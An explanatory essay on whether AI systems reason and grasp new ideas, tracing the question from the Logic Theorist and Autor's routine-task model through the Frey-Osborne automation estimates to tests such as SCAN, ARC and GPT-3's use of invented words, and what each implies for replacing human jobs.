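# Whether AI Can Reason and Grasp New Ideas, and What That Means for Replacing Human Work

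## What is being asked, and how the two questions connect

People disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems work problems out and take up ideas that are new to them, or only recombine the material their developers trained them on. The question is older than the current technology, but since general-purpose chatbots reached the public in 2022 it has mostly been about language models, the systems behind those chatbots. People also debate which jobs these systems will take over, and how soon. Many answer the question about jobs by answering the question about reasoning. Whether this works depends on what "reasoning" means, what counts as grasping a new idea, and what else has to happen before an employer replaces a person with a machine that can do the same thinking.

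### Language models

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. The network consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, the computer scientist Stratos Idreos explains training using the example of a network that sorts medical images by whether they show a tumour. The weights start out random. Developers feed in images whose answers they already know, adjust the weights when the output is wrong, and repeat this until most outputs are right. For a language model, the known answer is the piece that came next in the text.

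Prediction is only one stage of training. A model fresh from that stage does not behave like a finished chatbot, because in ordinary text the words after a question are usually not its answer (The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, 2026). Developers therefore train the model further to follow instructions. More recently, they have also trained models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the model first imitates worked solutions written by people and then goes through reinforcement learning, where outputs that score well make similar outputs more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can do the scoring because it can check the answer. Models trained this way are called reasoning models.

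All of that happens before anyone uses the system. During use, the model can also pick up a task from the text it is given, with no change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, if it is given two sentences about people acting bravely and asked for a third, it will usually write one. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made the idea well known in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, using GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They deliberately left open whether such a model learns the task on the spot or recognises one from its training. Much of the later argument is about this question.

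Whether AI can reason and grasp new ideas is hard to settle, partly because of contamination, which occurs when the training data contains test questions or close copies of them. A model trained on the answers may score well by reproducing them rather than by reasoning. Brown and colleagues searched for thirteen-word sequences that appeared in both their tests and the training text, and for a quarter of the tests they flagged more than half the questions. Yet scores on the unflagged questions were mostly about the same. For three reading tests, the training data contained the passages but, in every overlap the team inspected, not the questions and answers. An overlap is therefore a reason to look closer, and how much it inflates a score varies from test to test.

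### Two senses of reasoning

A system reasons in the *behavioural* sense if it reliably reaches correct conclusions that need several dependent steps, including on problems it has not seen before. It reasons in the *process* sense if it reaches its conclusions by steps that each follow from the ones before, regardless of how often those conclusions are correct.

Suppose an arithmetic test asks for sums of two three-digit numbers. There are 900 × 900 = 810,000 possible questions, few enough to store in a small file with all their answers. A program that looks up each question in this file and prints the stored answer scores 100 per cent without adding anything. A child who adds column by column and carries the tens might make a few slips and score 95 per cent. The program scores higher, although only the child reasons in the process sense.

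The order reverses if the test uses four-digit numbers. The table has no entries for them, but the child's method still works. Someone could build a bigger table, but one for twenty-digit numbers would need about 8 × 10³⁹ entries. The behavioural sense has to include unseen problems because any table that someone could actually build will then fail a well-chosen test.

Philosophers have asked whether testing could, in principle, catch every lookup table. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation a person could type in an hour, a number that is enormous but finite. At each turn, the machine searches for a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would reply sensibly to anything, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because all the cleverness belongs to the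 programmers who wrote the lines. He claimed only that some ways of producing the right behaviour rule out intelligence, and he allowed that Martians with mental machinery quite different from ours could be intelligent.

*In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a blog post, defends such tests but calls memorisation the best argument against them. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence but argues that its use of language is enough to show this, without looking at its inner workings. Nobody can build the machine, so the dispute does not bear directly on any product. A related practical worry is that a test score mixes several things. *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It* (2025) treats a model's results as a blend of reasoning, memorisation and guessing, and tries to separate them by altering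 the questions in controlled ways.

Writers today often disagree because they mean different things by "reasoning". In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) surveys definitions and finds that most describe reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically. He argues that language models do not do this, because a model is a function that maps the preceding text to probabilities for the next word, and its training rewards matching existing text without enforcing any rule of logic. Output that looks logical reflects regularities in the data. Højer proposes measuring how much the probabilities shift when someone rewords a problem without changing its logic, and how reliably a model draws the conclusion that a given rule permits. But he adds that even good results would show only that the function is stable.

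A pocket calculator is also a function from inputs to outputs, so describing a system that way doesn't show whether it applies a rule or looks up answers in a table. Højer's case rests mainly on what training does and does not teach a model, and on cases where rewording a question makes the model answer it wrongly, both of which can be tested by experiment.

Kempt and Lavie start from many of the same facts and reach the opposite conclusion. Reasoning models try different approaches, correct some of their own errors and build on text they have already produced. Kempt and Lavie argue that this is a form of reasoning, even if it is brittle because it isn't grounded in experience. They would rather ask whether it is "human-level" than whether it is "human-like", which puts them closer to the behavioural sense.

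A real network can also satisfy one sense without the other. The Harvard Gazette describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, and his colleagues trained a model on street directions in Manhattan. It gave accurate routes 99 per cent of the time. But when the team drew the map that those routes implied, it contained invented roads, leaps across Central Park and diagonals through the street grid. The model was small and built for one purpose, so the experiment does not settle what happens inside a general chatbot. It does show that a model can give accurate routes almost every time even when its implied map is wrong. Such errors might stay hidden until a closed street forced a detour.

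### Three grades of grasping a new idea

"Can it handle new ideas?" is also several questions. An invented word, *velled*, helps to separate them. It describes a delivery that arrives late even though every supplier sent its part on time.

**Applying** a new concept means using it correctly once someone has defined or shown it. Given the definition above and a list of dispatch and arrival dates, the solver picks out the velled deliveries. A late delivery with one tardy supplier is not velled, and neither is a delivery that arrived on time. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the simpler task of writing sentences with made-up words after seeing their definitions. For instance, they defined "farduddle" as jumping up and down very fast. The sentences were at least plausible, but they tried only a handful of examples and did not measure performance.

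**Inferring** a concept means working out an unstated rule from examples or by trial and error. Now the solver sees a dozen past deliveries, some labelled "velled", but no definition. The guess "velled means late" may fit the first four and fail on the fifth. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) includes a prompt that introduces the word "~foo", gives examples of answers that use the concept properly, and leaves the model to find the definition. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports four experiments in which language models matched the way people learn hidden logical rules more closely than symbolic programs with built-in logical concepts did. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which is close to inference from little evidence.

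**Inventing** a concept means producing a useful idea that nobody supplied and that was not in the training data. The model is given no word for the concept and no labels. For example, a warehouse manager has delivery records and finds that fining suppliers for lateness has not made deliveries more punctual. A useful new concept would be a separate category for delays that arise on the road, which account for much of the lateness. It is hard to judge whether a model has invented this concept, because a logistics textbook may well contain it under another name and the model could be recalling it. Such contamination also causes problems at the lower grades, but at this one it can decide whether the model counts as having invented the concept.

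Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an "Einstein test" to get round the problem, as Reed Albergotti (2026) reports in *the link between AI for art and AI for science*. The test is whether a system with only the evidence available to Einstein could rediscover relativity. Hassabis also has his own set of levels, which *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) lists as interpolation, extrapolation and invention. Only the highest level resembles its counterpart in the three grades. Interpolation and extrapolation describe how far a result lies from known examples, whereas applying and inferring differ in how much help the solver gets.

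### From capability to replacement

A *task* is one piece of work, and a *job* is a bundle of tasks done by one person who answers for them. The warehouse's delivery coordinator sorts late deliveries by cause, telephones hauliers, argues with suppliers about fines and takes the blame when a customer leaves. An occupation's *exposure* is the share of its tasks that a technology could do or speed up. If software could help with six of the coordinator's ten tasks, exposure is 60 per cent, but that does not mean 60 per cent of coordinators will lose their jobs. *Substitution* happens when software does a task in the worker's place, such as sorting the late deliveries. *Complementarity* happens when software makes the rest of the job more valuable. The same program can do both, for example if it sorts the deliveries quickly enough for the coordinator to ring the right haulier the same morning.

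For AI to replace people in a job, five things have to hold:

1. The system can do the thinking that the work requires.
2. It does so reliably enough.
3. The task can be separated from the rest of the job.
4. The system is cheaper than the person.
5. Demand and new tasks do not take up the freed labour.

*Capability.* An employer pays for results, so the behavioural sense of reasoning is the one that matters here. Work also varies in how well it requires someone to grasp an idea. The coordinator applies the categories in the company handbook, infers unwritten ones from how colleagues handle cases, and only occasionally has to invent one.

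Reliability matters because errors accumulate over a sequence of steps. If a task has twenty steps, each comes out right 95 per cent of the time, errors are independent and nobody checks the work, the whole task comes out right about 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, the figure is about 82 per cent. How much reliability is enough depends on the work. A February article in Fortune (2026) contrasts simple form-sorting, which has to be right every time, with parts of more complicated jobs where reasonably good results will do. The process sense of reasoning is also relevant to reliability, because a system that follows a general method should cope with an unusual case better than one that relies on stored answers. How a system reaches its answers is therefore a clue to how it will fail.

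*Separability.* According to the same article, programmers spend up to 70 per cent of their time on things other than programming, much of it dealing with other people. For a programmer at that upper limit, software that did all the programming instantly would free only 30 per cent of the working week. Responsibility is even harder to separate from the rest of a job. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* describes how the AI company Anthropic had its models run a shop. To make financial progress, Anthropic had to put one copy in charge of the goals and another in charge of the tasks, and the copy in charge of the goals still allowed excessive refunds.

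Running an AI system can be the smallest part of the cost of using it. Suppose, for illustration, that a half-hour task costs an employer $20 in wages and the system can do it for 50 cents. A person spends ten minutes checking the result, which costs $6.67. The system also makes a $500 mistake in 2 more of every 100 tasks than a person would, which adds an average of $10 per task. The total is $17.17, a small saving. With 3 extra mistakes per 100 tasks, the total is $22.17 and the person is cheaper.

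If AI makes a lawyer ten times as productive, legal services get cheaper, more people buy them, and there may be work for more lawyers than before. Fortune (2026) sets out this argument, which goes back to the economist William Stanley Jevons, in a May article. The effect on jobs depends on how much demand grows. At ten times the output per lawyer, a twentyfold rise in demand doubles the number of lawyers needed, while a fivefold rise halves it. People whose old work disappears may also move to tasks that did not exist before. Economists have modeled how these forces balance, with differing results.

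Public argument often takes one of two shortcuts through this list. The first is that AI cannot really reason, so jobs are safe. Vox's *AI doesn't have to reason to take your job* (2025) describes the premise as a popular view in 2023 that was still common among academics in linguistics and philosophy two years later. One failed condition is enough to block replacement, so people who argue this way don't need to discuss reliability, separability, cost or demand. But their premise is usually about how AI works, while the capability condition is about the results it can produce. They skip the step from one to the other, and don't ask whether the work needs reasoning at all. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reaches a similar conclusion in *9 reasons AI isn't going to take your job (yet)* (2026), but he considers more of the conditions. He points to the limits of current systems, and also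 argues that their mistakes can be hard to detect, which concerns reliability, and that "tasks aren't jobs", which concerns separability.

The opposite shortcut is to conclude that jobs will go because AI can reason. Technology executives' forecasts often reach the public in roughly this form. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that most white-collar work would be fully automated within 12 to 18 months, according to Market Monetarist's *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years* (2026). When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on the risks of AI that January, Fortune (2026) noted that the headlines focused on his prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs would disappear within one to five years. Anyone who reaches such a conclusion from capability alone has addressed only the first of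 the five conditions.

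## 1956 to 2016: Reasoning programs and the jobs thought to be beyond them

In 1956, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw completed the Logic Theorist, usually counted as the first AI program. They designed it to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program started with a few axioms, rules for turning one formula into another, and a theorem to prove.

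The program worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove. It first tried to turn an axiom or a theorem it already had into that theorem. For example, "if p implies not-p, then not-p" follows from the *Principia* axiom "if A or A, then A". Putting not-p in place of A gives "if not-p or not-p, then not-p". *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" can be rewritten as "p implies not-p", which completes the proof. If no match turned up, it looked for an easier problem. To prove B, it would find a known result of the form "A implies B" and then try to prove A.

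The possible sequences of steps in a proof multiply too quickly for a computer to try them all, so the Logic Theorist used rules of thumb, or heuristics, such as ignoring known theorems whose structure was too unlike the target. This made the search manageable, but the program could miss a proof. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, and its proof of theorem 2.85 was new and better than the original.

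The Logic Theorist reasoned in the process sense, because every line of a proof followed from earlier ones by an explicit rule. It reasoned in the behavioural sense only about problems that someone had already put into logical symbols. It could not learn new rules from examples.

### Simon's forecast and Dreyfus's reply

Simon's best-known prediction is that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original texts of early AI forecasts, traces it to a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations. In the same passage, Simon says people will still have work, because of comparative advantage.

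Suppose a firm has a machine that can process 100 invoices or settle 10 complaints in an hour, and a person who can process 10 invoices or settle 5 complaints. The machine is better at both. But the firm gives up ten invoices for each complaint the machine settles and only two for each complaint the person settles, so the person should take the complaints. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage* summarises Simon's conclusion that people and machines can all have work, whatever their relative productivity. The principle doesn't guarantee a decent wage, though. If the firm can rent a second machine for $4 an hour, the person, who settles half as many complaints, is worth at most $2 an hour to the firm.

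Simon thought people would keep their advantage in work on rough terrain, some kinds of open-ended problem-solving, and face-to-face services. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that this part of Simon's essay had held up remarkably well. Langlois also argued that building narrow machines would continue to make economic sense, whatever AI research achieved. That prediction has held up less well, since companies now sell the same language model for drafting contracts, writing software and answering customers.

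Not everyone in the field shared Simon's timetable. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in which 27 per cent expected adult human-level machine intelligence within 20 years and 42 per cent thought it would take more than 50.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the whole method was wrong. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, and the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that skilled people do not work by following rules, even unconsciously. A strong chess player sees that one part of the board matters and thinks only about that, rather than examining thousands of moves and discarding most of them. Writing down a rule for which part matters would not help, because someone has to recognise when the rule applies. A second rule for recognising that would raise the same problem, as would every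 rule after it. Dreyfus thought this chain stops at a practical feel for the situation, which people get from having bodies and living among other people.

*AI prediction case study 2* classifies Dreyfus's 1965 report as non-expert judgement backed by philosophical argument, and calls it famously combative. Muehlhauser expected to side with the AI researchers who had dismissed it, but after reading it he concluded that Dreyfus had been largely right about 1960s AI, and for roughly the right reasons. He also noticed that Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer programmed with explicit rules, a distinction that turned out to be very important.

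Explicit rules did work for narrow tasks where experts could state what they knew. In the 1980s Digital Equipment Corporation used a rule-based program called R1 to configure customers' computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Economists later built a theory of jobs on much the same distinction between work that can be described in explicit rules and work that can't.

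### Polanyi's paradox and the routine task

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." Most people can recognise a friend's face or ride a bicycle, but few could write instructions that would let someone else do the same. The economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain which work computers had taken over. A programmer has to tell the computer what to do, so work that nobody can fully describe stays with people.

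Autor had already built the idea into a model with two colleagues. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task *routine* if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. A task is *non-routine* if people do not understand its rules well enough to put them into code. Difficulty has little to do with it: long division is harder for most adults than reading a scrawled cheque, but in 2003 only the division counted as routine. The model divides work into four kinds:

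| Kind of task | Examples | Expected effect of computers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service | Replace workers |
| Routine manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly | Replace workers |
| Non-routine analytic and interactive | Testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing | Make workers more productive |
| Non-routine manual | Cleaning, truck driving | Little effect either way |

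The mathematics covers the first three. Let R be routine labour, C computer capital and N non-routine labour. Output is

Q = (R + C)¹⁻ᵝ × Nᵝ

where β, between 0 and 1, measures how much non-routine work matters in production. R and C are added together because a computer can stand in for a routine worker completely. N multiplies the result, so cheap calculation makes the person who uses it more valuable. A lawyer, for example, can write a better brief after a thorough search of past cases.

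When computers get cheaper, the routine wage falls in step with the price of computing, because no employer will pay more for routine labour than the same work costs by computer. If β is one half and the price of computing halves, the routine wage also halves, firms use four times as much routine input for each unit of non-routine labour, and the non-routine wage doubles. Some routine workers switch to non-routine work, and computers supply all the extra routine input. These wages are per unit of effective work, so a clerk who is poor at managing people may gain little from switching.

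Wladawsky-Berger (2014) quotes Autor's complaint that people overlook this second effect, which is that tasks computers cannot take over "are generally complemented" by them. People who conclude that workers will be replaced because AI can do some task ignore this effect.

### The evidence, and a left turn

To test the model, Autor and colleagues measured what people did at work. They combined census and survey data from 1960 to 1998 with the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, in which US Labor Department examiners had rated more than 12,000 occupations. They ranked jobs by how much of each kind of task they involved, on a scale where the average job in 1960 scored 50. Between 1970 and 1998, average non-routine analytic work rose by 6.8 points and non-routine interactive work by 11.5. Routine cognitive work fell by 8.7 points and routine manual work by 4.3.

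Other things changed over those decades too, including schooling and the number of women in paid work. But the shifts were largest in the industries that adopted computers fastest, and the link was small and statistically insignificant in the 1960s, before computers were common in workplaces. The link also appeared among workers with the same level of education, most clearly those who had finished high school or had some college. The work also changed within jobs that kept the same title. The government's 1976 careers handbook described secretaries as typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers, while the 2000 edition described them as training staff and doing research on the internet.

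This is good evidence that computers changed the mix of tasks, though the measures are rough. For instance, the team used finger dexterity to measure routine manual work, but surgeons need it as well as assemblers. When the team tried broader measures, the result for routine cognitive work was significant only in the 1990s. Their main estimate is that the model can explain 60 per cent of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers from 1970 to 1998. If they count only shifts between occupations, computers account for 20 to 25 per cent. They call the calculation illustrative, because firms choose their computers and their mix of tasks together.

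*The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) updated the study and restated its distinction between tasks and skills, which are a worker's capabilities for doing tasks. A machine can take over a task even though the worker's skill at it hasn't changed.

The theory's weak point was its list of non-routine tasks, which depended on what programmers could do at the time. The 2003 paper gives driving through city traffic as an example. In their book *The New Division of Labor* (2004), Levy and Murnane considered a driver turning left across oncoming traffic. They wrote that so many things affect the decision that it was hard to imagine finding rules that would reproduce it. In March 2004, the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best entrant covered less than eight miles of the course, which was about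 150 miles long. Five vehicles finished a similar race in 2005. In October 2010, Google announced that its self-driving cars had covered 140,000 miles, mostly on public roads, with a person ready to take over.

Levy and Murnane were right that nobody would write down a driver's rules. Google's engineers instead used detailed maps prepared in advance and software trained on examples. But a car that can usually make the turn is still far from reliable enough for a company to send out unattended. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, did not open a driverless taxi service to the general public until 2020, in Phoenix.

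### From 47 per cent to 9 per cent

Progress of this kind led Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, both at Oxford, to ask how many jobs computers could now do. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they assumed that computers could do almost any task for which there was enough data, except where one of three bottlenecks prevented it: perception and manipulation (handling irregular objects in cluttered places), creative intelligence (coming up with new and valuable ideas), and social intelligence (negotiating, persuading and caring).

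With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of the 702 occupations by hand as automatable or not, choosing the ones they felt sure about. They then described every occupation by nine ratings from a US government database, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and trained a classifier to predict the labels from those ratings. The classifier gave each of the 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. Occupations scoring above 70 per cent employed 47 per cent of US workers.

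Frey and Osborne estimated how many jobs it would become technically possible to automate, perhaps within a decade or two. They did not estimate how many would actually be lost, though newspapers often reported their result as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would vanish. The classifier also relied on the judgement of the people who labelled the first 70 occupations. Its success in predicting their labels showed that the labels were consistent, but not that they were correct.

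Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected to treating everyone with the same job title alike. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98 per cent chance of being automatable. Yet in a survey of individual workers' tasks, only 24 per cent of these clerks did their jobs with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Arntz and her colleagues estimated how Frey and Osborne's scores varied with the tasks that individual American workers reported, then used those estimates to score workers in 21 countries. Most jobs included some tasks that were hard to automate, so the share of jobs above the 70 per cent line fell sharply, to about 9 per cent both in the United States and on average across the 21 countries.

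The gap between 47 and 9 per cent is therefore poor evidence of how clever machines are, because both studies used the same judgements about what computers could do. Arntz and her colleagues were right that jobs with the same title differ, and that many include tasks that are hard to separate from the rest. But their lower figure is still affected by any mistakes in Frey and Osborne's original labels. It also depends on the cut-off, which counts a job at 65 per cent as safe but not one at 71 per cent.

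### The human reserve

The writers from Simon's essay to the 9 per cent estimate disagreed about numbers and dates, but they left much the same work to people, which was dealing with situations that nobody had spelled out in advance. Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers a 99 per cent chance of being automatable, mathematicians about 5 per cent and writers about 4.

Autor saw two ways to overcome Polanyi's paradox. One is to simplify the surroundings until the machine needs no judgement, which Simon had already suggested in 1960. Amazon's warehouse robots, for example, carry shelves along a prepared floor to people who pick out the goods. The other is machine learning, where the programmer supplies examples and the computer works out a rule from them. The philosopher John Danaher, in an article for the technology-ethics institute IEET, explains why Autor doubted that either would achieve as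 much as enthusiasts hoped. One of Autor's examples was a program that learns to recognise chairs from pictures. A traffic cone looks a little like a chair, and a person can rule it out by imagining sitting on it, but the program can use only the pictures.

In 2003, Autor and colleagues mentioned neural networks in a footnote, as a technology under development that had so far played little part in the computer revolution. In 2012, a network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs cut the error rate in a leading image-recognition contest from about 26 to 15 per cent. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players at the board game Go, after learning from human games and from playing against itself. Its programmers did not have to explain why a move feels right, which strong Go players often cannot do themselves. That same year Geoffrey Hinton,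 a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists, whose work includes medical diagnosis, which the 2003 paper had listed as non-routine.

The older theory did not distinguish common tasks that are hard to describe, such as recognising a face, from unfamiliar tasks. Machine learning can use many examples of a common task in place of a description, but unfamiliar tasks provide few examples. By 2016, machine learning had enabled computers to do many tasks that people could not explain how to do. Researchers had not yet shown that a network could take an idea it had just encountered and apply it correctly in a new context.

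## 2017 to 2022: Whether networks can use words and rules they have not met

A person who has just learned the verb "to dax" can follow the instruction "dax twice" without having heard those two words together. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that people can do this because they have rules that apply to any word of the right kind. They thought neural networks would lack this ability, which researchers call systematic compositionality, because the networks only associated things that had occurred together. Over the next thirty years many people tested the claim, with mixed results.

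### Jump twice

By 2017, neural networks dominated machine translation. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested the same kinds of network on SCAN, an artificial language with 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands. The network reads a command and writes out the actions. "Walk twice" becomes WALK WALK, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, because the agent turns before it jumps. "Jump left and walk twice" therefore becomes LTURN JUMP WALK WALK.

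Lake and Baroni first trained 180 network designs on a random 80 per cent of the commands. The best design got 99.8 per cent of the remaining commands right. A network trained on only 4 per cent of the commands could get about 93 per cent of the rest right. The test commands were new, so a lookup table would have scored nothing, but their parts had appeared in many similar combinations in training.

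In the harder test, the training data included "jump" only on its own, paired with the action JUMP, but included "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. The network then had to carry out commands like "jump twice". A learner who knows what "jump" means, and has worked out from "walk twice" what "twice" does, has enough information to follow that command. The best network got 1.2 per cent of these commands right.

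When Lake and Baroni held back "turn left" in the same way, the best score was 90.3 per cent. They attributed the difference to the network having seen left turns in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left". But one network that correctly handled "jump right and turn left twice" failed on "jump right and turn left". Anyone who understood the first command would get the second right, so a score of 90 per cent did not mean that the network had learned the rule.

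One fair objection to the "jump" test is that "jump" never combines with other words in the training data, so a network that learns not to combine it has learned a real pattern. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) explains the failure this way and reports a network design that did substantially better. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply to Lake and Baroni, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni had partly anticipated the objection by adding a few combined "jump" commands to the training data. The network's score on the other combined commands rose to 38 per cent with 8 examples and 88 per cent with 32. It could therefore learn to use "jump", but only gradually, whereas a person would need one example.

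Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, showed that much of the problem lay in the training. They trained a standard transformer, the design behind today's language models, on a long series of small tasks and shuffled the meanings of words between tasks. Because the meaning of "jump" kept changing, the network could not store it in its weights and had to infer it from the examples given with each task. On the "jump" test its error rate was 0.22 per cent, compared with 99.27 per cent for the same design with ordinary training.

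This refutes the strongest version of Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim, since a plain network can apply a new word systematically after practising with other new words. But the 2023 network got every command wrong in a SCAN test that required longer sequences of actions than it had seen in training. Lake and Baroni also ran preliminary experiments on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and concluded that whether it was systematic was at the very least an open question.

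### Skill and the speed of acquiring it

The 32 extra "jump" examples illustrate François Chollet's argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can get a high score on almost any known task by building their own knowledge into the system or giving it enough training data. Such a score is weak evidence of how the system would handle a different task. Chollet therefore defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and treated skill as only the product of intelligence.

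His definition takes account of what the system knew beforehand, how much practice it had, and how far the test departs from the practice. He calls the last of these generalisation difficulty, and defines it with a measure from information theory. Let H(S) be the length of the shortest program that solves the task on new cases, and H(S | P) the extra length needed to produce that program from P, the shortest one that works perfectly on the practice cases. Then

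generalisation difficulty = H(S | P) / H(S)

If the full solution takes 1,000 bits and someone who already has the practice solution needs another 300, the difficulty is 0.3. If the practice solution already works on the new cases, the difficulty is zero. Chollet's measure of intelligence gives more weight to success on difficult tasks and divides by the knowledge and practice used to achieve it. If two systems reach the same skill on the same tasks, the one that needed less knowledge and practice counts as more intelligent.

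Nobody can calculate H exactly for programs in general, so the formula is a guide to designing tests. Chollet's test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, about three on average, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to choose the size of the second and fill it in. The solver has three attempts, and only an exact match counts.

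In one of Chollet's examples, the grid contains a red shape and a blue shape, and the red one moves until it touches the blue one. Suppose it moves down four squares in the first pair and right two squares in the second. "Move red down four squares" fits only the first pair. "Move red towards blue" gives the right direction in both but doesn't specify where to stop. "Move red towards blue until they touch" fits both pairs and gives exactly one answer for the new grid. Solving this task requires inferring a concept from very little evidence, whereas SCAN mostly tests whether a network can apply one.

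The puzzles use no words or facts about the world. Chollet limited them to ideas he thought people have from infancy or soon after, such as objects, contact, small numbers and simple geometry. He kept 200 puzzles private so that developers could not write a solution for each. At least one of three people with high IQs solved each puzzle, but Chollet thought no existing machine-learning technique was suited to the test.

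He also expected that a system that solved ARC at a human level could learn a wide range of useful tasks from a few demonstrations, though he called this highly speculative and warned that the test might have shortcuts he hadn't foreseen. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that the benchmark measures aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than intelligence. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. Chollet wrote that he meant his definition to be useful, not the only correct one.

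The 2019 results for machines are out of date. OpenAI's o3 scored up to 87.5 per cent in December 2024, and *PotARCin* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-1 as nearly saturated. The benchmark's designers have released harder successors for this reason. *PotARCin* uses the original puzzles to test whether a system that produces the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related problems. The "turn left" errors raised the same doubt about a network that scored 90 per cent.

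### Farduddles

In 2020, many people saw a language model use a word that someone had just defined for the first time when GPT-3 wrote sentences with made-up words. Brown and colleagues began their prompt by defining a "whatpu" as a small, furry animal native to Tanzania. To show the model the format, a person wrote the next sentence, about travellers seeing some very cute whatpus. GPT-3's first attempt was for "farduddle", a made-up word for jumping, and described a little sister who "got really excited and she started doing these crazy farduddles".

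Brown and colleagues invented the verb "screeg", meaning to swing a sword at something, and gave it to GPT-3 to use in a sentence. GPT-3 added a past-tense ending, writing "we screeghed at each other for several minutes". The researchers produced all the sentences in one sitting and reported every attempt, so they had not picked out the successes. Unlike Lake and Baroni's 2023 network, GPT-3 had no special training for this and gained the ability by learning to predict text.

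The sentences are weaker evidence than they look, because most of them use only part of the definition. A "Burringo" was defined as a car with very fast acceleration, and GPT-3 wrote that the father of the family drives one to work every day. That sentence would work equally well if a Burringo were the slowest car on the road. In the sentence about the little sister, she could equally have been spinning or shrieking. GPT-3 had clearly picked up what kind of thing each word referred to, but the test could hardly show whether it had understood the rest of the definition. The new words also referred to existing concepts.

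*WinoDict* (2022) reports a stricter test. It takes questions in which a single word decides what a pronoun refers to, replaces that word with an invented one, and supplies a definition. For example, in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too glorp", "it" refers to the trophy if "glorp" means large and to the suitcase if "glorp" means small. GPT-3 and Google's PaLM scored at least 18 percentage points lower on these questions than on the originals. The smaller models scored close to chance, and larger ones did better. Without the definition, even the largest PaLM model, with 540 billion weights, did no better than chance.

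The last result matters most because a model that can answer only when the definition is there must be getting the answer from the definition. So by 2022 the largest models could apply a newly defined word, though less reliably than a familiar one. Size seems to have mattered for the invented-word sentences too. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) tried Brown and colleagues' prompts on two models about a hundredth the size of GPT-3. One wrote mostly fitting sentences, while the other sometimes just repeated the definition.

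### The octopus and the parrot

Some linguists thought that no result of this kind could show understanding. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which they define as the relation between the form and what a speaker uses it to communicate. They argue that understanding a sentence means working out the speaker's intention from the form, and that intentions are usually about something outside language. Because text provides only the form, they conclude that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text is used.

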